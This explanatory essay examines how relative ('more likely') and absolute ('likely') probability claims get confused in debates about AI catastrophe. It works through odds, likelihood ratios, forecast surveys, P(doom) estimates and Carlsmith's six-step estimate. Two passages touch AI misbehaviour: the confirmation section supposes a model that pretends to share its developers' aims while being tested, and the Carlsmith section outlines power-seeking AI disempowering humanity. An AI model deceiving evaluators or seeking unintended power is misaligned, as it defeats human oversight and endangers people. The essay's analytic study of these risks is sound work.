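# Relative and Absolute Probability Claims in Debates about AI Risk

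## What is the difference between "more likely" and "likely"?

Debates about AI risk involve two kinds of probability claim. A relative claim is that one probability is higher or lower than another, for example with some factor present rather than absent. An absolute claim is about how probable an outcome is, all things considered. "Human feedback makes a good outcome more likely" is a relative claim, and "a good outcome is likely" is an absolute one. The outcome in dispute is usually a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss caused by AI. A good outcome here means one without such a catastrophe. A person's absolute probability of catastrophe is informally called their P(doom), and researchers and public figures have given values from under 1% to over 99%.

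Many of the relative claims concern how developers build and inspect language models. Developers first train a model to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text, which is called pretraining. They then train it further by rewarding the answers that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model represents and computes by examining its internal workings.

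Two people can agree that RLHF makes a good outcome more likely even if one expects a catastrophe and the other does not. A person whose P(doom) is 99% may think it would have been about 99.75% without RLHF. A person whose P(doom) is 5% may think it would have been about 17% without RLHF. These two people agree on how much RLHF helps, since both think it multiplies the odds of a good outcome by four.

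### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a finding about RLHF has an 80% chance of turning up if the world is headed for a good outcome and a 20% chance if it is headed for catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, in favour of a good outcome.

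Bayes' rule connects the two quantities. Write G for a good outcome, C for catastrophe and E for the evidence. The probability of G given E is P(E | G) × P(G) / P(E), and the probability of C given E is P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E). Dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is the awkward term to estimate, and leaves

P(G | E) / P(C | E) = P(G) / P(C) × P(E | G) / P(E | C)

or, in words, new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio. The old odds come from the starting probability, the one a person held before counting this piece of evidence (statisticians call it the prior). Here is the same 4 to 1 ratio applied to three people who have not yet counted it.

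| Risk of catastrophe before | Odds of a good outcome before | Odds of a good outcome after | Risk of catastrophe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | about 96% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 76 to 1 | about 1.3% |

The evidence moves the person in the middle by 30 percentage points and the other two by about 3 and 4, but it changes all three people's odds by the same factor. Logarithms make this easier to see, because they turn multiplication into addition. In log odds to base 2, one bit is a doubling or halving of the odds, so evidence with a ratio of 4 to 1 moves everyone by two bits. The person at 99% starts 6.6 bits below even odds and finishes 4.6 bits below. Moving that person from 99% to even odds would take evidence with a ratio of 99 to 1.

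### Two senses of "confirm"

Philosophers of science found this ambiguity in the word "confirm" long before debates about RLHF. Rudolf Carnap separated two senses of the word in the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Branden Fitelson quotes his definitions in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*. Confirmation as firmness is "How probable the hypothesis H is on the basis of the evidence E". Confirmation as increase in firmness is how much new evidence raises that probability. Maher (2005) calls these absolute and incremental confirmation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if the hypothesis's probability given that evidence is above some threshold of at least one half. It confirms the hypothesis incrementally if the hypothesis is more probable with the evidence than without it.

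The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a rare disease. Suppose, to add numbers, that one person in 1,000 has the disease and a positive test is 50 times as probable in the sick as in the healthy. A positive result raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability just under 5%. The result is strong evidence of disease, but the patient is still probably healthy. In the table above, the 4 to 1 finding likewise raises the probability of a good outcome for all three people, but only the person at 50% comes to think it likely, and the person at 5% already did.

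A second example in the encyclopedia concerns an infection of unknown origin that antibiotics fail to cure. The failure counts against bacteria, so it supports each of several incompatible viral diagnoses. Evidence can give incremental support to all of them at once, but it can absolutely confirm at most one, since two incompatible hypotheses cannot both be more probable than not. Likewise, good behaviour in testing can raise both the probability that an AI model shares its developers' aims and the probability that it is pretending to, while lowering the probability that it would misbehave openly. Someone who reports only that the evidence favours a well-meaning model omits that it may also favour a deceptive one.

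Logarithms show how the two senses, firmness and increase in firmness, are related. The encyclopedia gives log odds as a measure of firmness. For increase in firmness, Fitelson sets out several requirements, including that the measure be zero when evidence and hypothesis are independent and at its maximum when the evidence entails the hypothesis. Of the measures philosophers had proposed, only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (or a measure that ranks cases identically) met them all. With these two measures, firmness after the evidence equals firmness before it plus the increase, which is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. A relative claim gives only the increase, so an absolute claim also requires the firmness before the evidence.

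The difference between "likely" and "more likely" is easy to understand once someone points it out, but people keep missing it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the distinction "extremely fundamental" and noted that it sometimes goes unnoticed. Carnap devoted almost all of *Logical Foundations of Probability* to firmness, or how probable a hypothesis is, but according to Fitelson, he still tended to switch between the two senses in his early work.

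The statistician Richard Royall made a related separation in *Statistical Evidence* (1997), this time into three questions. A person who has made an observation can ask how to interpret it as evidence, what to believe now, and what to do now. For RLHF, the answer to the question about evidence might be "4 to 1 in favour of a good outcome". The question about belief needs a starting probability as well. The question about action needs, on top of that, some view of what each available choice would cost and gain. (Giving everyone the same ratio is a simplification. "Catastrophe" covers many different scenarios, and people who think different ones are probable may disagree about how well the evidence fits.)

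### The 1995 contraceptive pill warning

In a well-documented case from medicine, a relative risk was reported without the absolute risk. In October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, those containing the hormones desogestrel or gestodene, doubled the risk of a blood clot in the veins compared with the previous generation. A written answer in Hansard (1996), the parliamentary record, gives officials' estimates at the time as about 15 cases a year per 100,000 women on older pills containing levonorgestrel and about 30 per 100,000 on the newer ones. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) gives the rise as 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, which matches those estimates after rounding. The risk therefore rose by 100% in relative terms and by 1 in 7,000 in absolute terms.

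The relative claim has held up fairly well. The European medicines regulator (EMEA) reviewed the later studies in *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001) and put the relative risk between 1.5 and 2.0, or about 30 to 40 cases per 100,000 woman-years of use compared with 20. It estimated that this difference meant 1 to 4 extra deaths per million woman-years.

The committee had advised that no one need stop taking the pill, as the MP Jeremy Bray reminded the Commons (Hansard, 1996), but many women stopped anyway. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year, and argues that the panic would not have happened if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. That is plausible, though nobody tested it, and the way officials made the announcement may also have contributed. After inquiries from broadcasters,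 they brought it forward to noon so that it could inform the lunchtime news. Doctors can also misunderstand relative figures. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists in which a third did not understand what it means for breast screening to cut deaths by 25%. Most of those thought it would save 250 women in every 1,000, when the best estimate was about 1 in 1,000.

A woman choosing between two brands that suited her equally well could use "twice the risk" to pick one. To decide whether to give up the pill, she needed to compare its risk with the risks of not taking it and of pregnancy. EMEA estimated 60 clots per 100,000 pregnancies, and 5 to 10 per 100,000 woman-years among women of childbearing age who did not take the pill. Women on the newer pills therefore had between three and eight times the risk of those non-users, but a lower risk than pregnant women.

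### What "more likely" can mean

A relative claim's baseline is the situation or state of knowledge used for comparison. Statements about AI often omit the baseline, partly because "X makes a good outcome more likely" can mean at least three things, each with its own kind of baseline.

On the evidential reading, learning X should raise a person's confidence in a good outcome. The baseline is what that person knew beforehand. Anyone who follows the field has known for years that developers use RLHF, so that fact can't raise their confidence now. For them, the claim must refer to an earlier state of knowledge or to something newer, such as how well RLHF has worked.

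On the comparative reading, worlds or systems with X fare better than those without it. The evidential and comparative readings always point in the same direction, but they can differ greatly in size. Suppose 90% of advanced systems will have some feature, and that 60% of those with it turn out well, compared with 20% of those without it. The difference between 20% and 60% looks large. But someone who knew these figures would already give a system a 56% chance of turning out well before examining it, because it probably has the feature. Learning that it does raises the chance only to 60%.

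The causal reading is that bringing X about makes a good outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been. This is the reading that matters to anyone deciding what to do, and neither of the others guarantees it. In the usual illustration, a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but forcing the needle down will not cause one, as *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) explains with an example from the philosopher James Woodward. *PROPHET* (2025), a paper on testing how well AI systems forecast, uses P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y given that someone has passively observed X to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y if someone intervenes to set X to x. Observational data does not directly give the second probability.

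The evidential and causal readings can even conflict. Suppose half of all AI systems are dangerous and half are fairly benign. Developers have some sense of which is which, and they use interpretability tools to audit 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the benign ones. An audit cuts the chance of a serious failure by a quarter, from 40% to 30% for a dangerous system and from 4% to 3% for a benign one. About 25% of audited systems then fail, compared with about 11% of unaudited ones, so an outsider who learns that a system was audited should worry about it more. Yet audits reduce failures, since the overall failure rate would be 16.5% if every system were audited and 22% if none were.

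Even when the meaning of "more likely" is clear, whether the claim is true can depend on the baseline. Common baselines in arguments about AI are an AI with goals drawn at random, an earlier model, and the speaker's own past expectation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives an AI with random goals a 0.1% chance of being safe to deploy widely, last year's model 50%, and the newest model 60%, and that five years ago they expected a model of this kind to have a 75% chance. The newest model's odds of being safe are then about 1,500 times as high as those of an AI with random goals and 1.5 times as high as those of last year's model, but half as high as the person once expected. An optimist and a pessimist could each quote one of these comparisons accurately, even though the probability is 60% in all of them.

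The random-goals baseline produces the largest ratio, a factor of 1,500, but it is probably the least informative of the three because no developer proposes to build such a system. It is relevant to arguments for catastrophe that assume an AI's goals will be more or less arbitrary. A pessimist whose probability estimate rests on other grounds can accept the ratio without changing that estimate.

### Conditional forecasts from an expert panel

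The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives comparative numbers from the ninth survey of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public, who answered between 19 May and 10 June. One question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which is a lower bar than extinction. Forecasters answered for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress by 2030, in which it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

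| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For 2100, "five times as likely" and "10%" are both correct. The multiple alone doesn't distinguish a rise from 2% to 10% from a rise from 0.002% to 0.01%, and the 10% alone doesn't show whether the speed of progress makes any difference. The multiple also depends on the date and on which outcome is described. For 2030 it is more than twelve, while for 2100 the chance of avoiding the catastrophe falls from 98% to 90%, a drop of about 8%. Because the multiple is a ratio of two medians, it may not match the ratio that any individual expert would give.

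The 10% is itself conditional, because it is the median expert's probability if progress is rapid. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75%, ignoring anything in between, would get 4% by weighting the two medians by those chances.

The same survey reports that experts think a major AI-driven harm event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, is "more likely than not" by 2050. This is an absolute claim, though its grammar makes it easy to mistake for a relative one. It compares the chance that the event happens with the chance that it doesn't, so it means a probability above 50%. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%.

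Whether rapid progress would cause the extra risk is a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that moving from the slow world to the rapid one "implies a five-fold increase" in the risk, which sounds causal, but elsewhere it says only that the scenarios let it "partially" identify the additional risk. Optimists and pessimists among the forecasters agreed on a possible mechanism, which is that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid AI progress may also differ from a slow one in other ways, such as fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, and those differences could account for part of the gap.

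In a conditional prediction market, bets on an outcome count only if some condition is met, and otherwise traders get their money back. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* points out that prices in such a market describe worlds where a thing happens, which is different from what would follow if somebody made it happen. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that a 90% chance of A given B is the chance of A for someone who observes B, and does not establish the chance of A for someone who brings B about. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight jokes that traders would surely rate the blog's readers as more charming and good-looking than other people, without supposing that reading it had made them so.

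The same caution applies to the gap between 2% and 10%. A government that wanted to know what slowing AI down could achieve would have to ask the panel a different question, about a world on course for rapid progress in which governments step in and slow it.

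## How is a likelihood ratio turned into a probability?

Turning a likelihood ratio into a probability takes seven steps. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio is the easy one, and most mistakes happen before or after it. In the invented example below, a new audit finds that advanced AI models rarely deceive the people overseeing them.

1. Define the outcome and the date. Here the question is whether an AI catastrophe happens by 2100.
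2. State a starting probability. The person puts the risk at 30%, so the odds of a good outcome are 70 to 30.
3. Check that the starting probability does not already include the evidence. The audit came out after the person had settled on 30%.
4. Estimate how probable the evidence is in each case. The person thinks such a finding had a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome will be good and a 30% chance if it will be bad, a ratio of 2 to 1.
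5. Multiply the odds by the ratio, which gives 140 to 30.
6. Allow for overlap with other evidence. The person had already counted an earlier audit with much the same result. Given that result, the new finding had a 75% chance of appearing in the good case and a 50% chance in the bad one. The ratio falls to 1.5 to 1, and the odds to 105 to 30.
7. Convert back to a probability. The risk is 30 / (105 + 30), or about 22%. Without step 6 it would have come out at about 18%.

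### Multiplying probabilities instead of odds

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025) gave an unusually explicit estimate of the chance that AI will doom humanity by 2040. He derived a starting probability of 30.63% from a chain of steps, then multiplied it by three numbers he called Bayes factors: 0.75 because past predictions of humanity's doom have failed, 0.2 because superforecasters think a catastrophe very unlikely, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. The result was 0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276, or 2.76%.

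A Bayes factor multiplies odds, but Robins multiplied a probability by his three factors, whose product is 0.09. His starting probability of 30.63% is equivalent to odds of 0.442 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.0397 to 1, or a probability of about 3.8%. A revised version of the post started from 37.5% and reached 3.38%, but multiplying the odds instead gives about 5.1%.

The shortcut is wrong because it lowers the probability of catastrophe without raising the probability of a good outcome. In Robins's case, 2.76% and the original 69.37% add up to about 72%. Dividing both by that total makes them add up to 100% and gives the correct 3.8% for catastrophe. For a starting probability p and a factor r, the shortcut gives rp, and the odds method gives rp / (1 − p + rp). When p is small, the divisor is close to 1, so the shortcut is nearly right. Here are the results for r = 0.09.

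| Starting risk | Shortcut | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 30.63% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 8.1% | 45% |
| 99% | 8.9% | 90% |

With these factors, the shortcut gives a probability of catastrophe of at most 9%, even for someone who starts out certain of it. It can also give impossible probabilities. Evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.09 multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 11, so the shortcut would put the probability of a good outcome at 11 times 69.37%, which is more than 700%.

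### Other people's estimates

The 0.2 is still a problem after the arithmetic is corrected. Robins used it to represent a group of superforecasters who, in a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave an average probability of 0.12% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. That figure is an absolute estimate. To turn it into a likelihood ratio, Robins needed to ask how probable such a low answer was if a catastrophe is coming, and how probable it was if none is. A factor of 0.2 means that the answer was five times as probable if no catastrophe is coming, for example 95% against 19%.

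That is hard to defend. Forecasters in 2023 might well have seen much the same public information whether or not a catastrophe was coming, and the study had recruited this group because its members were sceptical about AI risk. Suppose they had a 95% chance of giving a very low estimate in a safe world and an 85% chance in a doomed one. The factor is then about 0.9, which on its own lowers Robins's 30.63% only to 28%, whereas 0.2 lowers it to 8%. Robins did at least argue for the 0.6 in the right form, writing that developers are more likely to believe their work is safe if it is safe than if it is dangerous.

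Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Their model weighs evidence about whether AI systems and animals are conscious, and it relies on experts' opinions about what each system can do. They considered treating those opinions as evidence, which would have meant estimating what experts would say if a system had a given ability and if it lacked it. They decided against this because they had no principled way to choose the numbers, and with so few experts the choice would have had an enormous influence on the result.

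Robins changed his mind twice. In a debate on the show *Doom Debates*, hosted by Liron Shapira, he revised his factors and went from about 3% to 8%, which more than doubles the odds. Then in August 2026 Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, called the earlier method "completely wrong". He dropped two of the three factors and took a weighted average to allow for the superforecasters. His own chain of steps now gave 42.22%. The median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave 0.88% by 2050, and Robins put 60% of the weight on that:

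0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42%

Averaging is a more natural way to use someone else's absolute estimate, and Robins had in effect been doing it already. Multiplying a probability by 0.2 gives nearly the same answer as giving 80% of the weight to someone whose estimate is close to zero, and in 2026 he described the old factor as an 80% weight. Most of the rise from 3.38% came from the change of method, since switching to the new average while keeping the old 37.5% would have given 15.5%. The average still mixes two outcomes because, as Robins notes, the catastrophe in the survey is a lower bar than extinction.

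He also acknowledged that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged logarithmically, which would have given a much lower probability. 42.22% is 0.45 bits below even odds and 0.88% is 6.8 bits below. Their weighted average is 4.3 bits below, or about 4.9%. A linear average would give 4.9% only if Robins gave the superforecasters about 90% of the weight.

A linear average suits someone who thinks that one of the two estimates is right but is unsure which. It cannot fall below the higher estimate multiplied by its weight, which here is 40% of 42.22%, or 16.9%, so the answer would hardly have changed if the superforecasters had said 0.0088%. The log-odds average would have dropped to 0.3%, and a single forecast of zero would have made it zero.

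Averaging log odds has the advantage that forecasters get the same result whether they update before or after averaging. If Robins and the superforecasters both learned of evidence that favoured a good outcome by 4 to 1, their log-odds average would fall to 1.3% either way. Their linear average would be 6.3% if they updated first and 5.0% if they averaged first. Both orders give 5.0% only if the weights also shift towards whoever had thought the evidence more likely.

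Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran an AI forecasting system several times on each of 400 past questions. Averaging the answers improved accuracy, and averaging log odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities. But combining repeated runs of one system on questions that resolved within months is very different from combining the views of two groups of people who disagree about the coming decades.

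### Double counting and overlap

People easily forget step 3 when the evidence is a well-known fact. Anyone who estimates AI risk in 2026 probably knows that language models learn from human text and has already allowed for it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% but would have put it at 50% without knowing this, so the fact has already divided their odds by four. If an optimist reminds them of it and they divide by four again, their estimate falls to about 6%, even though they have learned nothing new. A pessimist makes the same mistake by raising an estimate because AI companies are racing each other when that estimate already assumed a race.

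One way to avoid this is to count only new evidence, such as a study that measures how strong the effect of human text is. The other is to start from an estimate that leaves the fact out, but it is difficult to imagine what one would think without knowing something so familiar.

Separate pieces of evidence can also repeat each other. Three findings that each favour a good outcome by 3 to 1 give 27 to 1 together only if they are conditionally independent. This means that for someone who already knew whether the outcome would be good or bad, learning one finding would not make the others any more or less probable. When that fails, the ratio for a further finding E₂ has to take the earlier one, E₁, as known:

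P(E₂ | G, E₁) / P(E₂ | C, E₁)

For example, suppose that each of three studies has a 60% chance of a reassuring result if the outcome will be good and a 20% chance if it will be bad, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. The second study is a follow-up that uses mostly the same data as the first, so it has an 80% chance of reproducing the first result and a 20% chance of producing an independent one. If the first result is reassuring, the follow-up has a 92% chance of also being reassuring in the good case and an 84% chance in the bad case, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. The third study is independent, so if all three are reassuring, their combined ratio is about 10 to 1. A person who started at a 90% risk should end at 48%, but multiplying three ratios of 3 to 1 would give 25%.

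Shiller and colleagues cite Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that rely on one wire report are slightly better evidence, but still weaker than two independent sources. Robins's 2025 factors were probably not independent either. If superforecasters give low estimates partly because past predictions of doom have failed, the factor of 0.2 already includes some of the evidence behind the factor of 0.75.

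Overlap between studies usually makes their combined likelihood ratio smaller than the product of their separate ratios, but dependence can also make it larger. If two studies are each reassuring 60% of the time in the good case and 20% of the time in the bad case, each has a ratio of 3 to 1, and multiplying gives 9 to 1. But if both are reassuring together half the time in the good case and only 2% of the time in the bad case, the combined ratio is 25 to 1.

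### The Rootclaim debate

Likelihood ratios multiply, so twenty findings with modest ratios of 3 to 1 combine to about 3.5 billion to 1. This became a problem in a debate about the origin of COVID-19. Rootclaim, Saar Wilf's project for applying Bayes' rule to contested questions, had concluded that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to debate anyone on its findings for $100,000. Peter Miller accepted and argued that the virus had spread naturally from animals. After about 15 hours of debate, both judges ruled for Miller.

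Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the calculations of six people who followed or took part in the debate.

| Analyst | Final odds |
|---|---|
| Peter Miller | about 500 billion billion to 1 for a natural origin |
| One judge | 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin |
| The other judge | 285 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Daniel Filan, a viewer | 25 to 1 for a natural origin |
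| Scott Alexander | 17 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Saar Wilf | 530 to 1 for a laboratory leak |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, though Miller did not mean his seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* explains that Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak to show what the numbers come to without any allowance for human error, and that Miller responded by multiplying some twenty stages to get even more extreme odds against a leak. Even among the four people who were not debating, the largest odds are more than 70 times the smallest.

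Some of the stages that Miller multiplied were probably related. Alexander gives the example of a short stretch of the virus's genome that helps it infect cells. Perhaps there was a 1 in 10 chance that laboratory scientists would choose an odd version of this stretch, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would put an odd addition in front of it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, but scientists who make one unusual choice may be following a strategy that makes the other more likely.

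Another dispute was about step 4. About 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market where the first known cases appeared, so Miller gave a leaked virus a 1 in 10,000 chance of surfacing there. Wilf replied that this is only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. It has to be compared with the chance that a natural outbreak would surface at the market, which he put below 3%. Even if Miller was right about the leak, the ratio would then be less than 300 to 1. (Wilf thought Miller's number was far too low as well.)

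Wilf also argued that a likelihood ratio should allow for the possibility that the analysis is wrong. A DNA test may have only a one in a billion chance of matching a random innocent person, but laboratories mix up samples and people get framed. If such problems produce a false match for 1 in 1,000 innocent suspects, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000 to 1, however many markers match. Alexander agrees but warns against overdoing it. Someone who lists a hundred far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and gives each a 1% chance will conclude that it probably won't rise.

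A single large ratio can also decide the result. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman objects that Alexander's 17 to 1 depends entirely on a factor of 5,000 from two items about the market. If those items were worth 300 to 1, Alexander's other numbers would give roughly even odds. One of the judges wrote that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", which seems fair. The calculations did not bring Wilf and Miller closer together, but they let a reader see how much depends on the market evidence.

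### Shrinking the ratios

One remedy for overlap is to shrink every ratio before multiplying, which statisticians call tempering. In log odds,

new log odds = old log odds + α × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

When α = 1, this is Bayes' rule for independent evidence. A smaller α raises each likelihood ratio to a power below one. For example, when α = 0.35, three findings with likelihood ratios of 3 to 1 combine to give about 3.2 to 1 instead of 27 to 1.

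Murphy tested tempering on 80 forecasting questions. A language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each batch of search results would be if the event was going to happen and how typical it would be if it was not, and the two ratings gave a ratio. Asking the model for the ratio directly produced inflated values, often in the wrong direction, which is a reason to estimate the two probabilities in step 4 separately.

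Murphy tried eight versions of this method, and the best α for each was between 0 and 0.35, where 0 means ignoring the evidence. The most accurate version scored 65.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 50. Ignoring the search results scored 63.1, and letting the model revise its probability by overall judgement scored 70.4. Murphy picked each α on the same questions used for scoring, so the scores for this method may be somewhat too high.

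Exponents this low probably reflect poor ratios as well as overlapping evidence, and there is no obvious way to choose an exponent for arguments about AI risk. The choice matters a great deal, since raising Robins's three factors to the power 0.35 would change his corrected 2025 result from 3.8% to 16%.

Grouping related evidence is an alternative to shrinking all of it. Shiller and colleagues give the example of judging a system's command of language from twenty tests of grammar and two of meaning. Their model first combines the grammar tests into one judgement and the meaning tests into another, so the grammar tests do not dominate merely because there are more of them.

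### The Digital Consciousness Model

Shiller and colleagues' results show what a Bayesian analysis can establish when nobody knows which starting probability to use. Their model uses 206 indicators, such as whether a system keeps a representation of itself, and interprets them under 13 views of consciousness. Every system starts with a 1 in 6 probability of being conscious, which they chose partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see. The evidence lowers this probability to about 8% for the language models of 2024 and raises it to 85% for humans. The table applies their published likelihood ratios to other starting probabilities. It includes ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

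| System | Likelihood ratio for consciousness | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28 | 76% | 97% | over 99% |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 34% | 82% | 98% |
| 2024 language models | 0.43 | 5% | 30% | 79% |
| ELIZA | 0.05 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

These figures are approximate because the model takes a linear average over the 13 views, so the overall ratio changes somewhat with the starting probability. For humans, Shiller and colleagues report 95% from a starting probability of 50%.

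Shiller and colleagues found that changing the model's starting probability did not change the order of the systems or, with one exception, whether the evidence counted for or against consciousness in each system. The exception was under one of the 13 views, where the evidence favoured consciousness in language models when the starting probability was a loosely held 50%, but counted against it when the 50% was more firmly held. The final probabilities varied so much that the researchers say it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious.

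The order of the systems is guaranteed to hold only if they all start from the same probability. Someone who started at 90% for language models and 10% for chickens could accept every ratio in the table and still end at 79% for language models and 34% for chickens.

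## Where does the starting probability come from?

Likelihood ratios update a probability, so they require a starting one. If ten independent findings each favour a good outcome by 2 to 1, together they favour it by 1,024 to 1. Someone who began at a 50% risk of catastrophe ends at about 0.1%, while someone who began at 99.99% ends at about 91%. Any final probability above 0 and below 100% is compatible with those ten findings, because dividing the final odds of a good outcome by 1,024 gives the starting odds that lead to it. Adding more findings doesn't rule out any of these probabilities, since it only changes the number to divide by.

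Shiller and colleagues could work around this because they ranked several systems that shared a starting probability. The risk of an AI catastrophe is a single number, so there is nothing to rank. People who state a P(doom) usually get their starting probability from one of four sources: the record of similar cases, a chain of steps leading to the outcome, a count of the goals an AI could have, or the estimates of experts and forecasters.

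### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the new one. The frequency of the outcome in that class serves as the starting probability. This works well for tomorrow's weather, but there is no record of a species building machines more capable than itself, so a reference class for AI risk has to consist of less similar cases.

Sceptics often cite failed predictions of doom, as Robins did with the factor of 0.75, or new technologies, which have done plenty of harm without ending humanity. Pessimists more often cite species displaced by more capable ones. Laplace's rule of succession can be used to compare these precedents roughly. If something happened in s out of n cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is (s + 1) / (n + 2) under the rule. If it hasn't happened in n years, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m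 / (n + m + 1). The counts in the first two rows below are invented.

| Cases counted | Record | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of humanity's doom | 0 of 100 came true | 1% |
| Major new technologies | 0 of 1,000 ended humanity | 0.1% |
| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago | 4 of 4 died out | 83% |
| Years since our species appeared | 0 extinctions in 300,000 | 0.02% by 2100 |
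| Years since the first nuclear weapons | 0 extinctions in 81 | 47% by 2100 |

The last two rows both rest on the fact that humanity is still here, but they differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Laplace's rule also starts by assuming that every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It therefore gives 50% when there are no cases, and the assumption still has much influence on the estimate when the record is short.

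The species comparison has well-known weaknesses. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls it suggestive but "far from airtight". Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, supposedly because humans are more intelligent, but chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build and train AI. Climate and small populations may have contributed as much as competition with our ancestors to the extinction of four other human species (the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and two from islands in South-East Asia).

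The technology class has the opposite problem. Electricity and vaccines don't make plans, so we may learn little from their record about systems that do. Carlsmith also mentions the class of detailed visions of the future, which counts against his own scenario because he suspects such visions are generally wrong.

Averaging over several classes replaces the choice of a class with a choice of weights, and one weight can determine almost all of the result. If someone gives 60% of the weight to technologies, 30% to predictions of doom and 10% to displaced species, the result is 8.7%, of which 8.3 percentage points come from the displaced species.

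The rows about survival are also open to an objection based on observation selection, the fact that some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Suppose one theory puts the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. Humanity's chance of surviving those 81 years was 44% under the first theory and 99% under the second. If survival is ordinary evidence, it favours the second theory by about 2.2 to 1. The objection is that anyone who does this calculation has survived, whichever theory is true, so the ratio should be 1 to 1 and even 300,000 years of survival would be no evidence of safety.

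Philosophers disagree about whether the objection works. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives because all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but still has reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. One can avoid the dispute by counting events that would have left witnesses. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have left most people alive to record it, so the absence of one since 1945 is ordinary evidence about how likely such disasters are. For the same reason, failed predictions of famine or collapse are better evidence than failed predictions of extinction.

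### Carlsmith's six premises

Decomposition estimates a probability without searching for similar cases. It splits the outcome into steps and multiplies together the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. In April 2021, Carlsmith used this method to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, and he considered only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.

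| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than tempting AI that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
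| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios in which a premise is false but AI takes power anyway. He called the numbers unstable. Low and high inputs for each step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

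In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. Changing only the first two steps, to 100% each, would produce 9.9%. He may not have reasoned this way, but AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that 65% for the first step now looks much too low.

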